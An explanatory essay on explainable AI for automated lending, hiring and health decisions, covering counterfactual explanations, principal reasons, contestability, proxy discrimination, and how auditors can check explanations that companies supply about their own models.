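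Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactual explanations, which they find by starting the search from different random points. Even a varied list usually contains only one type of explanation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods belong to one family, which gives sufficient reasons for individual decisions.

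### Principal reasons

American lenders explain refusals by listing the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. Barocas and colleagues quote official guidance that suggests two ways to choose them. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, or for all applicants. Neither comparison is designed to find the change that would have reversed the decision, and it is unclear whether lenders use either one.

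One applicant to the hiring screen passed the test but has a career gap and no experience. Her score of 2 is below the usual threshold of 6. As before, half of all applicants have experience, half passed the test and 10% have a gap.

| | Experience | Test | Career gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her points | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Average for invited applicants | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Average for all applicants | 1.5 | 2 | −0.2 |

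Compared with invited applicants, she loses 3 points for experience and 2 for the gap, so experience is the top reason. Compared with all applicants, she loses 1.5 points for experience and 1.8 for the gap, so the gap is the top reason. The two official methods disagree about a formula with three features. (The comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP.)

Fixing only one of these problems would not get her an interview. If she gained the experience but still had the gap, she would score 5. If she had no gap but still lacked the experience, she would score 4. The employer would reject her in both cases. The counterfactual is that she would have got an interview if she had had the experience and no gap.

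Principal reasons, though, have the advantage of showing which factors mattered most. Suppose a lender requires 600 points, and an applicant with 595 lost 60 for a past bankruptcy and 5 for a new credit card. The closest counterfactual is that the lender would have approved her without the card. This is true, but she would not learn from it that the bankruptcy lowered her score by twelve times as much. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals could similarly conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race, and leave people believing that the outcome was under their control.

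They see principal reasons as a way to justify a decision by identifying what counted most against someone, and counterfactuals as practical guidance. Principal reasons often justify decisions badly, because lenders may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. But a lender that already has the scores could easily provide both the largest deductions and a counterfactual.

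### What the advice takes for granted

An applicant who treats a counterfactual as advice assumes that she can make the change it describes. She can't remove a past career gap, and she can lengthen her time in a job only by waiting. Even a feasible change, such as a higher income, may require a new job, a raise or longer hours.

It matters which of these she chooses, because features rarely change one at a time. Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 50:

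score = income in thousands of euros + 2 × years in current job

An applicant who earns €39,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 39 + 6 = 45. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more income. She takes a new job that pays €44,000, but her years in the job drop to zero and her score falls to 44. If she had stayed another year and got a €3,000 raise, she would have scored 42 + 8 = 50 and got the loan. The explanation left out length of employment because that didn't need to change, so she had no warning that it mattered.

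Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent. One reason they give is that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. This supports using counterfactuals to find errors, but it doesn't show that they make good advice. Researchers who work on advice have proposed searching for the easiest action instead of the closest case, using a causal model to predict how each action would affect all the features. This requires building a causal model of the applicant's life, which Wachter and colleagues considered extremely difficult.

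Another assumption is that the model will stay the same. Lenders regularly retrain their credit models, for example after a recession or because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender must approve the loan if the applicant makes the change, even if the lender's model has changed. This would protect someone who spent a year following the advice, but it could also oblige a lender to make loans it now expects to lose money on, a risk that an expiry date on the promise would limit.

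Following the advice could also leave someone worse off if they overshoot the target. For example, a model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more. Lenders also set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so advice that helps a borrower qualify for an expensive loan may not explain how to get a cheaper one.

Finally, the lender doesn't know what else matters to the applicant, who might want to change jobs for better health insurance. It could give better advice if it knew about her health and family, but she may not want a lender to know these things. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her life to respect her choices. Letting her test changes on the model herself would avoid the intrusion, but with enough answers she could reconstruct the model. At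 a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations.

### Recourse and contestation

All this advice is about recourse, which means changing one's circumstances so that a decision accepted as correct comes out differently. Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong to have it reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain the difference using a lender who wants to predict whether a borrower will repay. A borrower who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan and tries to become someone who would, while a borrower who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid it.

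Recourse and contestation call for different counterfactuals. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, observe that recourse depends on features people can change, while the features an employer should not have used are often ones they can't change. "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger" is useless as advice, but it could be the start of a complaint.

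### When an explanation conflicts with intuition

Selbst and Barocas gave the most detailed account of how explanations could help people contest decisions, according to Freiesleben and colleagues. They argued that an explanation reveals a relationship in the model, which people can compare with their own sense of how the world works. If the relationship makes no sense to them, they may have found a mistake.

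Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a standard dataset of 1,000 German loans. They trained a decision tree that rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight in his case. Most people would expect a larger request to make approval less likely, so this looks like a clear error. (The tree is a poor model, which the researchers deliberately allowed to overfit. It was right about 68% of test cases, while approving everybody would have been right about 70%.)

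They reply to Selbst and Barocas that the error may lie in a different decision. Perhaps the tree should have rejected both requests, in which case the mistake is the approval at 1,382 and the applicant has no grounds for complaint.

The proof uses a model with a single feature between 0 and 1, such as the share of past bills someone paid on time. Each person's true chance of repaying equals this share, and the lender wants to approve anyone above 0.5, but its badly trained model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26 and objects that such a small difference shouldn't matter. She is right that the model treats similar people inconsistently, but both values are below 0.5, so neither person should get the loan and her rejection is correct.

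LIME can be even less informative. The model's estimate of the chance of repayment falls as the share of bills paid rises from 0.5 to 1, so LIME gives an applicant at 0.6 a negative weight for paying her bills, which should count in her favor. The model's probabilities are wrong, but it still correctly approves her and makes the right decision about everyone within 0.1 of her.

These cases correspond to different levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversing a decision to the weakest:

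| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision is wrong about the fact itself, such as whether she would repay | Overruling facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic | The decision is not the one her true features warrant | Wrong feature values, conflicts between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides some similar case wrongly | Counterfactuals or anchors that conflict with intuition |
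| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's probability is wrong for some similar case | LIME weights that conflict with intuition |

The argument is strongest against the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. Every threshold separates some nearly identical people, so even a perfect model would produce such conflicts. A conflict about direction is more serious. If asking for less can never make repayment less likely, the German tree can't be right both to reject the smaller request and to approve the larger one, and a lender can defend the rejection only by admitting that the approval would have been a mistake. This conflict doesn't entitle the applicant to the loan, but it is a good reason for someone to look at his file.

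The argument is weaker when people believe that a fact is enough to justify a decision, for example that large savings justify a small loan. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this kind of belief with the rule in an anchor explanation, and conclude that a conflict between the two again shows only an error somewhere nearby. But if the belief about savings is correct and the rejected applicant has large savings, her own rejection is wrong. Their counterexample describes a person to whom the belief doesn't apply. This does little to strengthen the case for explanations, however, because her savings and the belief are enough to prove her case without the anchor.

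### Evidence about the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards. One is a conflict between equally good models, which exists because of model multiplicity. Suppose a lender could have trained 100 such models, of which 30 would approve an applicant and 70 would reject her. If she deserves the loan, 70 are wrong, and if she doesn't, 30 are wrong. So whatever the truth, a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her:

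chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that reject)

This is correct before the draw, but she already knows that the lender's model rejected her. If she doesn't deserve the loan, that rejection is right however many other models disagree. Conflicting models therefore have much the same weakness as surprising explanations, since they prove that some model is wrong but not that the lender's is. They do show that her result depended on an arbitrary choice between models, which is a strong argument for a human review and perhaps for giving her the benefit of the doubt. It doesn't establish that she would repay.

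Wrong feature values are better evidence for contesting a decision. If the employer's records show a career gap the applicant never had, correcting the entry gets her the interview, and the employer can hardly object without questioning its own model. To find such errors, people need to see the data held about them and test the model on corrected values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

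Counterfactual explanations are more useful here than the paper's criticism of them suggests. An applicant who has no gap but is told "Without the gap you would have had an interview" knows immediately that something is wrong and that the error changed the result. Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because someone might otherwise have to check tens of thousands of entries without knowing which ones mattered. What-if access also provides counterfactuals, but the applicant chooses which ones to test.

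The remaining kind of evidence is a relevant fact that was not among the model's inputs. If a detection program flags a student's essay as cheating, the student might present handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The drafts should override the program's result, even if that result was the best possible from the text alone.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions are the best possible with and without it. As printed, the theorem holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and has 200 applicants who all appear to have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and 30 default. If new evidence shows that 100 of them have a 75% chance and the other 100 have a 95% chance, the lender rejects the first 100, of whom 75 would have repaid, and approves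 the rest, of whom 5 default. The number of wrong decisions rises from 30 to 80.

The lender is still better off by its own standards. A threshold of 80% implies that a default is four times as bad as turning away a good customer, and with errors weighted this way, the lender's total falls from 120 to 95. Using weighted errors in the theorem repairs it, and the practical conclusion still holds. A bigger difficulty is that the lender usually has no model that includes the new facts, so a person has to judge them. Applicants will also submit only facts that help them.

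An applicant can use all three kinds of evidence to hold decision-makers to their own principles, but not to show that the principles are wrong. If people with career gaps do perform worse, the employer's decision may be correct in the paper's sense, and her objection that it is unfair to penalise them is an ethical one, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

### Letting people choose the questions

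Huang and Grote also allow ethical objections, and they require less evidence. They distinguish information sufficient to overturn a decision from information sufficient to trigger a review, and they count a decision as contestable if the applicant has enough to trigger a review. This removes part of the disagreement about surprising explanations. The German applicant can't prove that he deserves the loan, but the reversal between 1,344 and 1,382 could well justify a review. If the standard were too low, though, almost everyone would be entitled to a review, because most models make some errors and an error in a similar case would be enough.

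Counterfactuals help most in cases of discrimination. "You would have got an interview if you were white" may be enough for a complaint by itself. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals changed the race of both black students, which is evidence that their predictions depended on race. If race had made no difference, a counterfactual that left it unchanged would have been closer to the real case. But the counterfactuals for the three white students didn't change race, although they came from the same network. A counterfactual that doesn't mention race is therefore no evidence that the model ignores it.

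Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, even if it isn't the closest. An employer might correctly tell an applicant that one more year of experience would have got him the job, but that doesn't excuse the fact that being white would also have got him the job.

Other complaints require more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs because of a personality test. Even if he could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would still have to show that his illness affected the result and had little to do with how well he would work. In a hypothetical medical case, a model predicts that a vegan will suffer from chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he ate meat. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so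 the usual link between a vegan diet and iron deficiency doesn't apply to him. Freiesleben and colleagues would call his thalassaemia diagnosis overruling evidence. The counterfactual shows him that his diet was the reason for the prediction, but he needs medical knowledge to see why that matters.

Huang and Grote are less optimistic than Wachter and colleagues about using counterfactuals to find data errors, since the explanation a person receives may not involve the incorrect entry. A bank that has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio could find the error more easily by asking applicants to check their records.

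Huang and Grote mainly propose letting people test several counterfactuals of their own choosing, which is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want. Freiesleben and colleagues want this access because they assume that an honest lender wants to correct its mistakes, while Huang and Grote propose it because they assume that the two sides are adversaries and that a company may choose explanations that protect it.

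Both papers propose limiting the number of tests, because unlimited access could expose the model or other people's data. This is a serious problem for discrimination complaints. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination on three characteristics, with one alternative for each, she would need to test seven combinations, and for ten characteristics, 1,023. With few tests, she would have to know which combinations to try, so Huang and Grote suggest giving people access to case workers who understand the model, the law and earlier complaints. For example, a case worker who knew Behm's medical history could have suggested starting with the personality test.

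## Proxies and design choices that feature weights do not show

The hiring screen can favour men even though it has no entry for sex. Because that entry is missing, an applicant who suspects sex discrimination can't test the screen by changing her sex, and no coefficient, attribution or counterfactual for the screen will include sex.

Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, with equal experience and test results, but 15% of the women and 5% of the men have a career gap. A quarter of each group has the experience and passed the test, and the screen invites those of them who have no gap:

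women: 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25%

men: 0.25 × 0.95 = 23.75%

### Direct use, proxies and unequal outcomes

Someone who calls this screen sexist might mean that it uses sex directly, that it uses a proxy for sex, or that women do worse under it. A model uses sex directly if sex is an input and changing it can change the decision. This screen does not do that. A proxy is a feature that carries information about another characteristic. The career gap is a proxy for sex, because women make up 75% of the applicants with a gap but only 50% of all applicants. It is a weak proxy, since guessing that everyone with a gap is a woman and everyone else is a man would be right only 55% of the time. Even so, it accounts for the whole difference in invitations between women and men.

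A model can also use a proxy without producing unequal outcomes. At a threshold of 5, the screen still subtracts two points for a gap, but it invites 25% of men and 25% of women.

US lenders leave race and gender out of their models to comply with fair-lending law, but *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models can still favour certain groups. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes the two legal doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group disproportionately, unless the practice serves a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory alternative could not reasonably meet.

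### Comparing outcomes by group

The usual measure of unequal outcomes is the adverse impact ratio, the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate divided by the other group's. For the hiring screen, it is 21.25 / 23.75 = 0.89. Blattner and colleagues report that 0.8 is a common benchmark and that some firms use 0.9 internally, so the screen would pass at 0.8 but narrowly fail at 0.9.

This test can reveal a disparity that no list of features would show, and an outsider can run it without access to the model. It requires many applicants and a record of each one's sex, which an employer may not keep. Even with 1,000 applicants of each sex, a screen that treated both alike would produce a difference of at least 2.5 points by chance about 18% of the time.

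A model can approve two groups at equal rates and still treat them differently. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and weighs the other's income more favourably. Approval rates would not reveal this difference, but comparing the two applicants' feature attributions might.

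### Tracing a disparity to features

Once an investigator has found a disparity, the next step is to find out which features produce it. Datta, Sen and Zick proposed a method for this, called quantitative input influence, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). The analyst chooses a quantity *Q*, such as one person's chance of an interview or the difference between two groups' invitation rates. She then replaces one feature with random values from the whole population, leaves the others alone, and measures the change:

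influence of feature i = Q(original data) − Q(data with feature i randomised)

| Feature randomised | Women invited | Men invited | Difference | Influence on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.25% | 23.75% | 2.5 points | |
| Experience | 21.25% | 23.75% | 2.5 points | 0 |
| Test | 21.25% | 23.75% | 2.5 points | 0 |
| Career gap | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0 | 2.5 points |

Unlike permutation importance, this method measures decisions instead of errors, so it can detect a harmful criterion that is unrelated to job performance.

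Randomising a single feature can be misleading when features overlap. Suppose the employer records career gaps on both the application form and the CV, and subtracts two points if either shows one. If the analyst randomises only the form entry, the same people still lose points because of the CV entry, and the difference between women and men falls only from 2.5 points to 2.25. Randomising only the CV entry has the same effect, so each entry appears to contribute 0.25 points, although together they cause the entire difference. Datta, Sen and Zick therefore also randomise sets of features and can average each feature's contribution with Shapley's rule, which gives each entry 1.25 points.

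To use the method, the analyst must be able to run the model on invented applicants and must know how the features are distributed in the population. Like interventional Shapley values, the method breaks correlations between features, so some invented applicants may be impossible. It also can't explain why more women than men have career gaps.

A simpler approach is to average ordinary SHAP values separately for each group. In the hiring screen, the average attributions for experience and the test are zero for both sexes. For the career gap, the average is −0.1 for women and +0.1 for men, which accounts for the whole difference between their average scores of 3.2 and 3.4. When developers averaged the size of attributions over the whole pool, the same feature came last, with a 9% share. This is a strong argument for using attributions in discrimination cases, provided someone compares them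 by group. The analyst should explain decisions as well as scores, because the 0.2 difference in average scores would be the same at a threshold of 5, where women and men do equally well.

Other methods define disparity differently. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) measures how much information a decision carries about a person's group. It offers one way to divide that information among features when the analyst can change the inputs and another when she can't. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) proposes limiting the importance of sensitive inputs to a decision, including importance that comes from their correlations with other inputs. If the employer listed sex as an input but the formula ignored it, such a Shapley share would attribute only about 0.08% of the variance in decisions to sex. A limit on that share would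 have to be extremely strict to catch a screen that invites women about a tenth less often than men.

### What the model predicts

All these methods take the model's output as given. But developers have to decide what the model should predict before any feature gets a weight, and a bad choice can harm a group even if the model predicts accurately.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed this with a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used insurance records, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost the following year.

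The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

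The algorithm predicted costs fairly well. Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs, such as $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the cost gap, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

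Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as White patients to qualify. Anyone applying the adverse impact ratio would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. The researchers found the bias because they had medical records with measures of health separate from cost. When they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, the Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

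They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
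| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A perfect attribution for the original algorithm would have shown how each feature raised or lowered predicted cost. If past spending had ranked near the top, a doctor might have wondered why it mattered so much in a score for health needs. A one-line statement that the score predicts cost would have raised the same question more directly than the weights.

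The doctors who reviewed patients did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health from the same group, the figure would have been 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same features and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

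### Labels, thresholds and missing data

Labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns from, can be biased even when developers choose a sensible target. Suppose the employer wants to predict who will work well and uses supervisors' ratings as labels. If supervisors mark people down for having taken time off to raise children, a model trained on the ratings will learn to penalise career gaps and will predict the ratings accurately. The rejected applicant's attribution for her gap would be −1.8 whether the penalty reflected poor work or prejudiced supervisors.

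Credit records may have a similar problem. Blattner and colleagues cite advocacy groups' argument that lenders have unfairly charged minority borrowers higher prices. Higher payments make default more likely, so a model trained on those defaults would overstate the risk of lending to those borrowers on fair terms.

Some outcomes never enter the data. An employer who has never hired anyone with a career gap has no evidence about how such people work, and a lender normally observes repayment only by people it approved. A coefficient alone does not show whether it is based on thousands of relevant cases or none.

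The threshold also affects disparities, as it does in the hiring screen, so larger lenders that haven't yet chosen one often calculate the adverse impact ratio at several thresholds.

### Whether explanation tools find disparities

Blattner and colleagues report how FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools on credit models. The researchers trained the models on American credit records from 2009 to 2017. The records did not include race, so the researchers inferred who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. Six companies and the research team then used their tools to identify the ten features that contributed most to disparities in each model.

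To check the answers, the researchers resampled the applicants so that a named feature, such as the number of bankruptcies, had the same distribution in both groups. They then compared the improvement in the adverse impact ratio with the effect of equalising randomly chosen features.

| How the tools chose features | Tools | Average gain, one feature | Average gain, top three | One feature beat random choice |
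|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance and correlation with group | 6 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 98% |
| LIME or permutation importance and correlation with group | 2 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 88% |
| No measure of importance | 3 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 19% |

These are large gains on a ratio where 1 means equal approval rates. They are good evidence that an investigator can use attributions, combined with information about group membership, to find relevant features. The tools in the last row either looked for features that predicted minority status, whether or not the credit model relied on them, or removed extreme values from one feature at a time.

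However, the named features do not necessarily cause the disparity. Equalising bankruptcies also changes everything that tends to accompany them, such as past defaults. When the researchers changed only the ten named features, in the direction that should have helped minority applicants, the average ratio improved from 0.57 to 0.84 for logistic regression but worsened from 0.63 to 0.51 for a complex ensemble of decision trees. On average, two of the best tools had nearly eight of their ten features in common for the simple models and fewer than six for the complex ones.

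### Whether they help to reduce them

Two companies recommended dropping the features most closely related to disparities and retraining the model. The new models were not significantly fairer, and they often predicted defaults much less accurately. In the hiring screen, dropping the career gap works because nothing else in the formula is related to sex. But if the employer also recorded years worked and years since leaving school, a retrained model could recover the gap by subtracting the first from the second. The credit models had hundreds of features, so there were many more ways to replace a missing one.

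Automated searches for fairer models did better. One of them added the disparity to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

prediction error + λ × disparity between groups

Raising λ puts more emphasis on fairness, so a lender can train several models with different values of λ and choose among them. Another search varied the combination of features and settings without using race, and a separate team had the job of comparing the resulting models. None of these approaches required a list of the features responsible.

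The improvements also held on a second sample in which the minority share was about 30% instead of 20%. This is more encouraging than Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, where reweighting the training data seemed to work until the city tried the model on live applications, but the lending researchers never ran that test on their own models.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to explanation tools. The data provider had hidden the names of some features, so the companies could not use their knowledge of credit to judge whether a feature was reasonable or to replace it with a better one. Lenders have made such replacements, for example by using the ratio of debt to income instead of income alone. Dropping features mechanically worked badly, but a lender who understood the features might do better.

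In an earlier paper with the same title, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) also mention the option of running a finished model on hypothetical groups of applicants before a lender uses it. A regulator could do this even with a model too complex for anyone to read.

Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that post-hoc explanations are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model treats groups fairly, because doing so depends on causal assumptions that the data cannot confirm. That is a good reason not to accept a SHAP chart as proof of fairness, but an investigator can still use attributions to look for problems. If the attributions point to the career gap, she can rerun every application without it and see whether women and men then get interviews at the same rate.

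## Checking an explanation supplied by an interested party

An employer can easily check whether a career gap affected its automated decisions by rerunning every application without the gap. An applicant can't run this check, so she has to rely on the employer's explanation, and the employer may have reasons not to mention the gap.

### The conflict of interest

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes. Their first premise is that the two sides in a dispute want different things from an explanation. A bank that refuses a loan knows the customer might use its explanation to prove discrimination, so it prefers one she can't contest. In contrast, when a company and doctors develop a tool to detect skin cancer, everyone wants the most informative explanation.

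They then point out that the bank picks the explanation method, the settings, the baseline and the model itself, and that different methods often disagree. In one of their examples, changing SHAP's baseline from one group of people to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. In data on German loans, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. A linear model and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) agreed on 94% of diabetes patients, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on which model made it.

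The third premise is that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so a court has nothing against which to check the bank's explanation. The bank can therefore choose the explanation that suits it without saying anything false.

The hiring screen offers the same opportunity. For the applicant with a career gap and no experience, one of the two official methods for choosing principal reasons put experience first, and the other put the gap first. An employer that fears a sex discrimination complaint could choose the method that names experience, and its calculation would be correct. Bordt and colleagues also cite research showing that companies can make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

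The third premise is weaker when the question is precise. "Why was I rejected?" has many answers, but "Would I have got an interview without the gap?" has only one, and the employer would have to lie to hide it. A regulator could also prescribe the method, settings and baseline in advance, but the company could still choose among equally accurate models that give different explanations. The two sides' interests are not always opposed either, since a bank that deals with the same customers for years has something to lose by misleading them. Bordt and colleagues accept that repeated dealings encourage honesty, but many applicants receive only one explanation of one refusal.

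### The bouncer

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its own automated decisions to a nightclub bouncer. Suppose the bouncer illegally turns a visitor away because of his skin colour, but tells him the problem is his white shoes. The visitor can see that his shoes are white, but he can't tell whether the bouncer turns away everyone who wears white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation from a remote model always leaves this doubt, because some rule that ignores the forbidden feature would have produced the same decision in that one case.

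Several visitors can check an explanation better than one can, by comparing their decisions. If one is turned away for wearing white shoes and another gets in wearing them, the shoes were not the whole reason. More generally, they need to find two people who are alike in every feature the company admits to using but who get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan show that at least one such pair of possible cases exists whenever a model relies on a hidden feature. The pair doesn't prove that the hidden feature is illegal, since a company may also hide a lawful criterion from its competitors.

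A rule is easier to contradict than an attribution. If a bouncer says only that white shoes counted against a visitor, admitting someone else in white shoes doesn't contradict that explanation, because a smart jacket may have outweighed the shoes. The two visitors would have to match in everything else for the comparison to prove anything.

To see how hard it is to find a contradiction, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German loan data. They treated employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status (a single entry in the data) as features that a lender might hide. They then gave each of 50 applicants the other applicants' values for these features. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of decisions on average, but swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. If each pair has a chance *p* of revealing a contradiction, the chance of finding at least one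 in *n* pairs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 99% chance of success, an investigator would need about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9%.) A company that limits the number of queries could block her long before that.

Anti-discrimination groups already test nightclubs by sending people who differ only in skin colour. They compare the bouncer's decisions and do not need to know his reasons.

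### How many decisions an auditor needs

Applicants usually can't send matched testers to a lender, but they could pool the decisions and explanations they have received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many of these pairs an auditor would need. It treats a local explanation as a simple rule and the region of cases the rule covers. For example, "Nobody with a career gap gets an interview" covers all applicants with a gap. An explanation fails if its rule is wrong about more than a chosen share of the people in its region. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the company's explanations fail.

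The auditor can check a rule only against decisions about other people whom the rule covers. Since 10% of applicants to the hiring screen have a career gap, 100 decisions will include about ten that test the rule about gaps. If a rule covers one applicant in a million, the auditor needs about ten million decisions to get ten that test it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that pooling evidence from different regions doesn't solve this problem in general. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the number of decisions needed can grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also describe an auditing method for which, leaving out constants and logarithms, the following number is enough:

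1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

Here γ is the share of errors at which an explanation fails, ε₁ is the auditor's tolerance around that share, and ε₂ is the acceptable error in the final estimate. Halving the smallest region doubles the second term.

Regions tend to be small because a simple rule can imitate a complicated model only over a short distance, and with many features few people are close to one another. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an extreme example in which the population lies on three nested spheres. The model accepts everyone on the inner and outer spheres and rejects everyone on the middle one. They consider explanations that draw a straight boundary through a ball-shaped region around a person on the outer sphere. Any such explanation is either wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. That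 limit is a ninth of the population with three features, one person in 19,683 with ten, and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

"Auditing Local Explanations is Hard" concludes that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy. That is too sweeping for simple tables of data, where the paper suggests auditors could check rule-based anchor explanations. Its spheres example is also deliberately difficult, and its general result concerns the worst model for each auditor. That result doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't specify the region where an explanation applies.

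Even an explanation that passes the audit can mislead. The employer could tell the applicant with a gap and no experience that nobody without experience gets an interview. No decision would contradict this, but she wouldn't learn that the gap would have ruled her out even with experience.

### Auditing a system from outside

Journalists and researchers can often see only a company's past decisions, and can't get explanations or submit new cases. A common workaround is to train a stand-in model on those decisions and explain the stand-in. The Markup, a news organisation, did this in 2021 to investigate how Amazon ranks products. It collected the first and second products from many searches and trained a random forest to predict which of the two Amazon had put first. Measured by SHAP values, the most important feature was whether the product was one of Amazon's own brands, followed by the product's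 reviews.

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the audit with The Markup's model and four others. The five models were between 69% and 72% accurate. All of them ranked Amazon's brands first, but the order of the remaining features depended on the model. The main finding therefore holds across all five models, but Amazon could dismiss the other findings as products of the journalists' choice of model. Rudin made the same objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. It has some merit here because even the most accurate stand-in model got 28% of the pairs wrong.

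Rawal and colleagues propose a method that needs no separate stand-in. Unlike LIME and SHAP, which alter the inputs, Rule of Thumb measures how much knowing a feature helps someone guess the output. It approximates the system's output *C*(*x*) with a sum:

C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)), summed over the features in J

*G* is the best guess about a person when nothing is known about them, and the value of feature *j* shifts that guess by fⱼ(xⱼ). For yes/no decisions, *F* turns the total into a probability. During training, the software hides features at random, so the sum has to give a good guess from whatever set *J* remains. The feature with the largest shift, up or down, is treated as the most important for that case. One round of training covers every case, and the auditor never has to query the company's system.

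In the Amazon data, Rule of Thumb also put Amazon's brands first, but it gave weight to whether Amazon was the seller, a factor the earlier analysis had missed. Rawal and colleagues see this as a possible sign that Amazon favours other companies' products when it sells them itself. They also tried the method on models built to mislead LIME and SHAP. In each of ten experiments, it ranked the feature that determined the decisions first in more than 89% of cases. LIME and SHAP did so in at most 5% of cases, with one exception.

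However, the method finds associations, not what a system uses. In the hiring screen, it would give some importance to an applicant's sex, because women are more likely to have a career gap, so sex helps predict the decision when the gap is hidden. That could alert an investigator to a disparity, but the investigator would be wrong to conclude that the screen has an entry for sex. Amazon presumably sells most of its own brands itself, so the importance of the seller may partly reflect the brand.

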